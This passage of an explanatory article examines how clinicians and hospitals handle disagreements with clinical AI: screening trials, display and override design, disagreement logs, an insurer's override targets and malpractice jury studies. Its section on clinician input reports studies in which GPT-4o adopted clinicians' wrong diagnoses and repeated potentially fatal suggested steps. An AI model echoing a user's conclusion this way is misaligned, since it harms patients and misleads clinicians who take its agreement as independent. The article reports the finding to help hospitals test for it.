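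| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman when a radiologist had flagged her, yet they found twice as many cancers among the women flagged by the AI. The researchers warn, in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the difference in recalls needn't reflect mistrust of the AI, because the signs it picked up may have been less obvious to a radiologist. That is plausible, but the panels would still probably have found more cancers with the same number of recalls if they had accepted more of the AI's flags and fewer of those from a lone radiologist. The gain would be smaller than the table suggests, since the panels presumably already recalled the women whose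 AI flags looked most suspicious.

An experiment in Strasbourg gives better evidence about how people respond to AI itself. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women. The radiologists saw the first reader's marks and had the final say. The researchers decided at random whether the first reader was an AI system or another radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which it was.

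After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds that the second reader would reach the correct answer were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. This was mainly because second readers overruled more of the AI's false alarms than of their colleagues'. They had seen figures for the AI's expected accuracy beforehand, so their scepticism may have been well founded. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a colleague had marked.

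Revealing the first reader's identity to second readers raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. The study's abstract attributes this to disclosing that the first reader was AI, but the figures in the results also cover human first readers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing that the reader was AI.

Even with this extra scrutiny, final decisions were correct less often when the AI read first (80.8% of cases) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised so many more false alarms to begin with. The setting was also artificial. More than a third of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. The size of these effects could be quite different in practice.

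### A trial of the whole workflow

The strongest evidence that AI can improve breast screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still made the decisions.

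According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with similar false-positive rates (1.5% and 1.4%). In an earlier analysis, the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Over the next two years, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings. That is 12% fewer, but as the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

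Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer cancers between screenings. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many are in each group.

MASAI supports using AI in this way, but it doesn't show who should have the final say when the AI and a radiologist disagree. The trial introduced the sorting and the marks together, so the benefit could have come from either or both. It also didn't randomly assign who decided disputed cases, so it can't show whether radiologists would have found more or fewer cancers if they had overruled the AI less often.

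A British trial called EDITH, which began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026, will test whether AI can replace one of the two human readers, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years. Only one of the 22 London readers had used AI before, and their decisions did not affect patients. EDITH could show whether arbitrators dismiss as many correct flags after months of working with the AI, when a woman's diagnosis depends on their decision.

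## How and when to show the expert the AI's opinion

The breast screening studies differed in when people saw the AI's output. Arbitrators in London could see its marks while they made their decisions. In Aberdeen, two people finished reading each mammogram before anyone saw what the AI had flagged, so the researchers could count the extra cancers it detected. Any hospital that installs an AI adviser has to choose when its experts will see the output.

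### Who gives an opinion first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested tests before giving their own. The other group first wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them into the chat with the case, and could revise them after reading the AI's response.

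Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% before they had AI help. The three-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

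These results slightly favour showing the AI's opinion first. However, when the physician went first, the AI was given her answer before it produced its own, which can make its advice less useful. No group tested having the physician commit to an answer first and the AI respond without seeing it.

The main reason to record the doctor's view first is to show what the AI changed. Suppose the AI suggests pneumonia and the doctor's final diagnosis is pneumonia. She may have thought so all along, or she may have suspected a lung clot until she read the AI's answer. Without a record of her first opinion, both cases look like agreement.

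After physicians in the physician-first group saw the AI's response, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13, so the losses cancelled about an eighth of the gains. This calculation was not possible for the AI-first group.

Committing to an answer might also make doctors reluctant to change it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions helped physicians who hadn't yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. But the physicians in Everett's trial did benefit from late advice.

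On a ward that shows the AI's opinion first, doctors may agree with the AI more and more often because they rely on it too much, and the hospital can mistake this for success. To check, the hospital could ask doctors to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's in a random one in 20 non-urgent cases, then count how often they changed it for the better and how often for the worse. In the trial, physicians took about a minute longer per case when they gave their opinion first.

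### Whether the AI sees the clinician's opinion

Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but its answers often matched what the physician had typed. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* by giving GPT-4o the same cases with and without the physicians' answers. GPT-4o's list of possible diagnoses included at least three of the physician's in 8.3% of runs without the physician's answer and 79.4% of runs with it.

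In the main experiment, 21 versions of eight language models each attempted 61 published cases 20 times. When given an expert's list of possible diagnoses that contained the correct one, the models listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain came from repeating the expert's answer. When given a misleading list without the correct diagnosis, the models did 5.4 points worse on average than with no list. GPT-4o did 29.8 points worse, while Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected.

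The misleading input also recommended harmful next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues then tested what happened when a clinician argued with the AI. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis in 100% of cases when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 with more reasoning switched in about 26% and 6% of cases. Suppose that a doctor and an AI system disagree, and that one of them is right, with an equal chance of it being either. If the doctor argues for her diagnosis and GPT-4o switches to it, the chance that she is right would rise only from 50% to 51%. If GPT-5 switches, it would rise to 81%. But GPT-5 usually kept its answer even when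 the clinician was right, so if it doesn't switch, her chance would fall only to 44%.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so a hospital would have to test the one it uses. The safest design is to give the software the doctor's observations but withhold her conclusion until it has stored an answer. For example, she would enter "tender calf" at the start, because the AI needs that evidence, but leave out "probably a muscle strain" until later, because her opinion could bias its answer.

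Some tools, such as Penda's AI Consult, have to see the clinician's plan because their purpose is to comment on it. AI Consult's approval was somewhat informative, since treatment errors were half as common in the visits it finally rated green as in those it rated red. For tools like this, Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning largely undid the damage to diagnosis from misleading input, but didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs worked better. Averaged across the models, it cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

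An AI that sees the doctor's diagnosis may repeat it. If a doctor types "probably reflux" for a patient with chest pain and the software agrees for that reason, the notes appear to contain two opinions when there is only one. A hospital can check for this by rerunning a sample of past cases with the doctor's diagnosis removed. If the AI's answers often change, its agreement shouldn't count as a second opinion.

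### What to show with the advice

An AI system can show its confidence, its reasons or its past error rate with its answer. This is meant to help clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. To test whether it does, researchers have to include some wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

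| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by how many of the 40 mammograms each covers. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than the "AI", and only slightly. That group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

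A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. On scans where the AI had marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but both experiments suggest that junior staff need the most protection from wrong advice.

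**Explanations help less than one might expect.** In the trial of acute respiratory failure described earlier, the biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Some explanations showed exactly what was wrong by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians' accuracy still didn't recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) also found that sound predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the AI would do more harm than good if more than about 28% of its predictions were as misleading as the biased ones.

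Explanations add little even when the AI is useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Working alone, they were right in 82.5% of cases. This rose to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The small gain from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance.

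Explanations in words may work better. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with images. Three of the four groups also received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes.

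The figures only weakly support that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw only the answer. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), which explains part of the gain. The evidence against showing a list of five possible diagnoses is clearer. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a long list looks complete. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so other cases might give different results.

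**Warnings about particular answers look more promising.** In the first Lahore trial, described earlier, errors planted in the AI's advice lowered physicians' scores, even though consulting the AI was optional and only about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light color based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

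The traffic light may work less well in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other models could probably spot them fairly easily. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same one and give it a green light. It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the traffic light rather than the accuracy figure.

A general accuracy figure can also mislead a doctor who disagrees with the AI. Northwell's radiologists would benefit more from knowing how rarely the flags they dispute turn out to be real clots. If the software shows a confidence level for each case, the hospital should check that about 90% of the answers marked "90% confident" are right.

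For treatment decisions with no clear right answer, the software could leave out the recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that showed 25 intensive care physicians other kinds of information about patients with sepsis, such as unusual features of the case or what colleagues had done for similar patients. One prototype estimated the risk that the patient would need a second drug under whichever plan the physician selected. This could suit Dr. Parker, who needs to know the risks of each option more than she needs a recommendation. But if the software recommends nothing, doctors have nothing to override, and the hospital will find it harder to notice when they and the AI disagree.

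A hospital can't tell which display works by asking clinicians which one they prefer. The radiologists in Spitzer's study found the formats about equally helpful, but they were more accurate with some than with others. A bad display can lead a junior doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis because the explanation is fluent. To detect this, the hospital has to measure how many of the AI's wrong answers doctors accept. It also has to measure how many of the right answers they accept, because a display that made doctors reject everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

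### How much effort an override should take

Overriding the AI can require one click, a written reason or a colleague's agreement. Requiring more effort can reduce errors even if it doesn't make anyone think harder. Suppose doctors would override an AI 100 times on a yes-or-no question, and having to write a reason deters a random 20 of them. If 70 of the 100 overrides would have been wrong, the requirement prevents about 14 wrong overrides and 6 right ones, so there are about eight fewer errors. If only 30 would have been wrong, it prevents about 6 wrong overrides and 14 right ones, so there are about eight more errors.

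A hurdle to overriding the AI might therefore have helped the clinicians in the ear study, whose overrides were mostly wrong, but not the radiologists, who were mostly right when they contradicted the fracture software.

Ideally, the effort of overriding the AI would deter mainly bad overrides, but there is little evidence that it does. Among the drug alerts described earlier, pop-ups that required a reason for overriding had no clear advantage, and doctors who needed a pharmacist's password to override an alert still overrode most of them.

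One click is enough to override the AI when a mistake is easy to reverse or the AI is often wrong. Asking the doctor for a short reason makes sense when an override could leave a serious danger untreated, such as withholding antibiotics after a sepsis alert. A hospital should require a colleague's agreement only if most overrides of that kind have proved wrong, the harm could be severe and the patient can wait. Even then, the doctor needs a way to act alone in an emergency.

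The effort needed to accept or override the advice also matters. If accepting takes one click and overriding requires a written paragraph, a tired doctor has a reason to accept that has nothing to do with the patient. For important decisions, the hospital could ask for a one-line reason, whether the doctor accepts or overrides the advice.

Making overrides harder will usually make them rarer, whether or not decisions improve. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) used a formula to simulate overrides from old hospital records of 6,689 heart cases, without clinicians making any of the override decisions. The formula counted an override whenever a score fell below a threshold. The score combined the AI's stated confidence, the length of its answer and how closely its diagnosis matched the recorded one. The reported override rate fell from 87.6%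 to 33.3% after the researchers adjusted the formula and its thresholds, so the result doesn't show whether clinicians would trust the AI more or make better decisions.

Real override rates can mislead in the same way. Take 100 disagreements on a yes-or-no question, in which the AI is right 60 times, and compare an original screen with two possible replacements (the numbers are invented):

| Screen | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Final decisions that were right |
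|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Replacement A | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Replacement B | 30 | 28 | 86 |

Both replacements reduce overrides, and A reduces them more, but only B improves decisions. **A hospital should count a fall in overrides as a success only if accuracy rises with it.**

When overriding is too easy, doctors dismiss warnings before they could have read them. The hospital can detect this by measuring the time between the warning and the click. When overriding is too hard, a doctor who can't reach a colleague at night may give a treatment she believes is wrong. The log will show that she accepted the advice, so the hospital should also check whether doctors override less often at night and whether day staff then reverse more of the night's decisions.

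Simulation can test an override procedure without putting patients at risk. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients, including a mannequin they could examine, and prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug. The AI's advice was safe in some cases and deliberately unsafe in others. Doctors in a pilot agreed with the labelling of advice as safe or unsafe 93% of the time. A hospital could run similar sessions in which some doctors can override the AI with one click and others need a colleague's agreement. It could then count how often each group follows unsafe advice and how often it rejects safe advice.

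## What to record about each disagreement

A count of overrides can't show whether doctors were right to override. To find out, a reviewer has to look at individual cases, often months later, and needs a record of what information the doctor and the AI system each had, what each concluded and what happened next. The table shows a record of one invented disagreement, with the reason for including each field.

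| Field | Example entry | Why record it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system and version | Clot detector 4.2, installed 3 March | An update can change which mistakes the AI makes |
| Information the AI had | Tonight's chest CT; no notes or blood tests | The doctor may have known something the AI didn't |
| AI's output and confidence | Clot in a small artery of the right lung, 71%; doctor opened the alert at 02:16 | Reviewers can check whether "71%" is realistic and whether the doctor saw the alert |
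| Doctor's view beforehand | No clot (saved at 02:15) | Without it, deferring to the AI looks the same as agreeing with it |
| Doctor's view afterwards | Still no clot | Shows whether the AI changed her mind |
| Who decided | Radiologist on call, alone | Shows who had the final say and whether a colleague was available |
| Reason | Blurring, because the patient breathed during the scan | Reviewers can check it against the scan |
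| Urgency | Answer needed within an hour | A second opinion may not have been possible |
| Action taken | Reported "no clot"; no blood thinner; ultrasound of the legs in the morning | Treatment can change the outcome |
| Later outcome | Ultrasound clear; patient well after 90 days | May show who was right |
| Reviewers' verdict | Small clot probably present; leaving it untreated was reasonable | Helps when the outcome can't settle the matter |

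The patient recovered without treatment, but that doesn't show that the radiologist read the scan correctly. The reviewers thought it showed a small clot, which may have dissolved by itself. They needed to give separate verdicts on the diagnosis and the treatment, because the AI was probably right about the diagnosis and the radiologist's plan was still reasonable. Because she had mistakenly reported that there was no clot, nobody asked the patient whether to treat it.

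Many of these fields also appear in MedLog, a logging standard for medical AI. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it every time the AI is used, whether or not anyone disagrees with it. The software opens a record as soon as the AI starts, so an entry exists even if the AI crashes, and adds the outcome when it becomes known. None of MedLog's nine fields is specifically for the doctor's first opinion, the urgency or a reviewer's verdict, so a hospital would have to add those.

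The University Hospital of Bern used MedLog for 114 days with an AI system that warns of failing circulation or breathing in intensive care. Staff had complained about alarms just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

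The log also showed that the older a patient's last laboratory test was, the lower the AI's risk estimate, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff couldn't see this fault, and a log that covered only overrides would have missed it, because doctors can't override a warning that never appears.

Software can fill in most of the record, but the doctor has to supply her opinions and her reason. This should take very little time. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta et al., 2026) recommends one or two clicks, since a clinician may handle dozens of recommendations an hour. At 40 an hour, even ten seconds each would take almost seven minutes. It also recommends recording what the clinician did instead of following the advice, because a reviewer who sees only "rejected" has nothing to compare the advice with.

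### What an override or an acceptance can mean

Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who each see a patient with heart failure. The AI recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that makes hospital stays for heart failure about 26% less likely.

- Clinician A, an experienced doctor, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts the advice.
- Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it by himself. He refers the patient to a cardiologist.
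- Clinician C is also new, and accepts the advice because she accepts 95% of what the AI recommends.

The log contains two acceptances and one override, but only Clinician A's response helps much in judging whether the advice was good. Clinician B's override shows that he needs training or support.

Payment rules can also lead to overrides. If a clinic earns money for each visit, a referral brings in more income and a late start on the drug loses none. If the clinic's income depends on the patient's health, it has a reason to start the drug at once. Clinicians are unlikely to mention this in a reason box. Singh and colleagues think that payment shapes which services a clinic has set up and what its staff have learned to do, and that clinicians rarely change their habits from one patient to the next according to who is paying.

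A clinician may also override the system because they know something that isn't in the record, disagree about the evidence, have no time, or have to follow a hospital protocol. Each cause needs a different response, so a single override rate for all of them isn't much use.

Confusing these causes is especially dangerous if the software learns from overrides. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject the heart failure drug because they don't feel able to start it. If the software treated every override as evidence that its advice was wrong, it would learn to stop recommending a good drug. The override rate would then fall because there would be no recommendation to override, and the software would appear to have improved. A hospital should therefore record what its AI has stopped recommending.

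Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to the overrides of skilled clinicians. In one of their examples, experienced doctors override the heart failure advice 15% of the time and the newest nurse practitioners 80%, which suggests that the advice is sound and the new staff need help. That is a sensible first guess, but experienced doctors can share bad habits, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, or accept advice without thinking. The researchers work for Altitude, a company that has deployed such a system, and haven't yet published tests of the framework's predictions. A hospital should review some of its experienced doctors' decisions before training other staff to copy them.

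Clinician C may be careful even though she accepts 95% of the AI's advice. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a perfect clinician would accept 95% of its advice. Her judgment is useful if she accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases. If she accepts 95% of its advice whether it is right or wrong, the advice she accepts is right 80% of the time, so her approval adds no information. If a colleague accepts 95% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice, about 90% of what he accepts is right.

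Outcomes can also mislead, because a warning that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that this can make a working system appear to get worse, and that allowing for it can prevent harmful retraining. Software that learned from these apparent false alarms might stop warning about the patients its warnings had helped.

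### Reviewing agreements, and hiding who said what

A log of disagreements leaves out cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. These were common in the skin cancer study, so reviewers also need a random sample of agreements.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases a month, including 400 disagreements. It reviews all 400, plus 200 of the 9,600 agreements, and finds that the AI and the expert were both wrong in four of the 200. That suggests about 190 shared errors a month, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be from 50 to 480. Even if the reviewers had found none, there could be up to about 140 shared errors a month. At five minutes each, the 600 reviews would take 50 hours. A hospital that can't spare the time can review a random sample of the disagreements instead of all 400, but it shouldn't let staff pick the memorable ones.

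**Reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the AI.** Otherwise they may give a colleague the benefit of the doubt, as the adjudicator in the lung nodule study may have done. Someone should rewrite both answers in the same short form, put them in random order, and let the reviewer choose "neither". Reviewers should judge the decision before they learn the outcome, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless. The hospital can ask reviewers to guess which answer was the AI's. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the rewriting isn't hiding the source.

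Here is how much difference a review can make. Two wards use the same AI system for a yes-or-no question, and it gives 150 wrong answers per 1,000 on each (the numbers are invented):

| | North ward | South ward |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 60 (6%) | 180 (18%) |
| Overrides that were wrong | 40 | 50 |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 130 | 20 |
| Final decisions that were wrong | 170 | 70 |

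North ward's doctors do worse than the AI alone, while South ward's doctors make fewer than half as many errors as it does. A manager who saw only the override rates would probably conclude that the AI was working well on North ward and that South ward's doctors needed to trust it more. Reviewing only the overrides wouldn't correct that impression, because South ward has more wrong overrides than North. The difference is in the advice that doctors accepted, where a random sample of 100 answers from each ward would contain about 14 errors on North ward and two on South.

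### When the override rate becomes a target

Suppose the manager tells South ward to cut its override rate to 6%. If its doctors give up two-thirds of their overrides at random, they lose about 87 good ones and 33 bad ones, and wrong decisions rise from 70 to about 123.

The American insurer UnitedHealth reportedly set a target of this kind. Its subsidiary NaviHealth managed rehabilitation for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people. NaviHealth's algorithm compared each patient with a database of 6 million others and predicted how long the patient would stay in a nursing home. In articles from 2023, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* entry for the news outlet STAT, Casey Ross and Bob Herman describe internal documents with a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five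 hours. The target had earlier been 3%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

At NaviHealth, physicians had the final say on whether a patient got more time. Case managers ran the algorithm, gathered the medical records and decided whether to argue for an extension. Former employees told STAT that the company could discipline or dismiss case managers who missed the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals. In messages from 2021, before the 1% target, staff complained that physicians had overruled them and cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics.

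NaviHealth said it didn't use the algorithm to decide coverage, and a spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only". The documents and the former employees' accounts are strong evidence that the company treated the predictions as much more than estimates. Several of these employees thought the algorithm itself was useful and blamed how managers applied it.

A target can also make the algorithm look accurate. If staff have to keep stays close to its predictions, the length of those stays can't show whether the predictions were right. In 2019, the algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, although she couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. The number of days paid for matched the prediction almost exactly until a judge ruled that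 the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

Hospitals don't usually profit from a low override rate as directly as an insurer profits from shorter stays. But a doctor whose manager ranks her by overrides has a similar incentive to give in to the AI and to record whatever reason looks safest. She may also worry about how the log would look in court. Hospitals can set targets for completing reviews on time and for the share of final decisions that were right, but they should investigate the override rate rather than set a target for it.

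### How many hospitals keep such records

Few hospitals seem to have published evidence that they record these disagreements. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians before launch, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterward. The title overstates this finding, because a study that doesn't mention continuing oversight may have ended at launch, and 12 studies can't show what most hospitals do.

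Larger searches also found little evidence on monitoring clinical AI. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 papers, but only 18 met their criteria, and just a few of those reported monitoring AI in live use. They excluded hospitals' unpublished reports, so hospitals probably do more monitoring than the review found. An earlier review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, included 39 sources, but a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure.

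*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviews two AI projects at George Eliot Hospital in England, one for detecting fractures and one for prostate scans. The hospital's team scored how ready each project had been at the start. Both got full marks for data protection and ethics, but only 40% and 20% for monitoring and rules on when to stop using the AI, the lowest scores in any category. With the fracture software, it was unclear who staff should go to when they disagreed with the AI. The team rated its own work from memory and records, so the percentages are rough, but it had little reason to score itself too low.

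Hospitals that keep a log still have to decide which results should make them act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists this among the unanswered questions, along with how to check an AI system when outcomes arrive late or are missing for many patients.

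## Who is blamed, and what the law requires

A doctor who overrides an AI system often leaves a record of its warning. If the patient is harmed, a jury may see that record. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much difference this makes in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether the jurors learned its error rate. The results for the brain bleed include a figure from Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with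 AI could face legal jeopardy*, in the last row:

| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share of jurors who blamed the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was only about six points lower than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had contradicted the radiologist's reading.

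Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted the AI.

A second experiment suggests that a radiologist can avoid much of the extra blame by reading the scan before she sees the AI's output. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 mock jurors judged another radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after seeing the flag.

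That 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, although the two studies recruited different people. Recording the doctor's opinion first might therefore protect her in court, though the second reading takes time. A hospital needs that record anyway to find out what the AI changed.

### Blame for a harmful treatment

The AI's warnings were always right in both experiments, so these experiments can't show how people judge a doctor who follows bad advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied a harmful treatment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who got worse because of her chemotherapy dose. Her doctor had chosen either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the hospital's AI had recommended either the same dose or the other one.

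The researchers surveyed 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision:

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
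|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. German physicians were especially forgiving of a nonstandard dose that the AI had recommended. All three groups gave the lowest rating to a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose after the AI had recommended the standard one.

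Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally, but for the US adults their test could rule out only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.8 points or more. Their study repeated an earlier study of 2,000 US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which also found that accepting the AI's advice reduced blame. These results suggest that malpractice law may discourage doctors from overriding AI, whereas some legal scholars had feared it would discourage them from following it.

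### How the AI can win without being right

If missing a disease is 20 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary follow-up, then by the threshold explained earlier, following up is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. An unnecessary follow-up does the doctor little harm, but she could be sued if she dismisses a recorded flag and the patient turns out to have the disease. If a miss is 100 times as bad for her as an unnecessary follow-up, her own threshold is about 1%. In the earlier example of a disease that 1% of patients have, flags that only the AI raised had a 2.7% chance of being right. She would follow up all of them, though the patients would be better off if she didn't.

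The incentive to follow the AI is weaker when doing so is dangerous. A nurse who gave a large dose of fluid to a dialysis patient because of a sepsis alert could also face a lawsuit.

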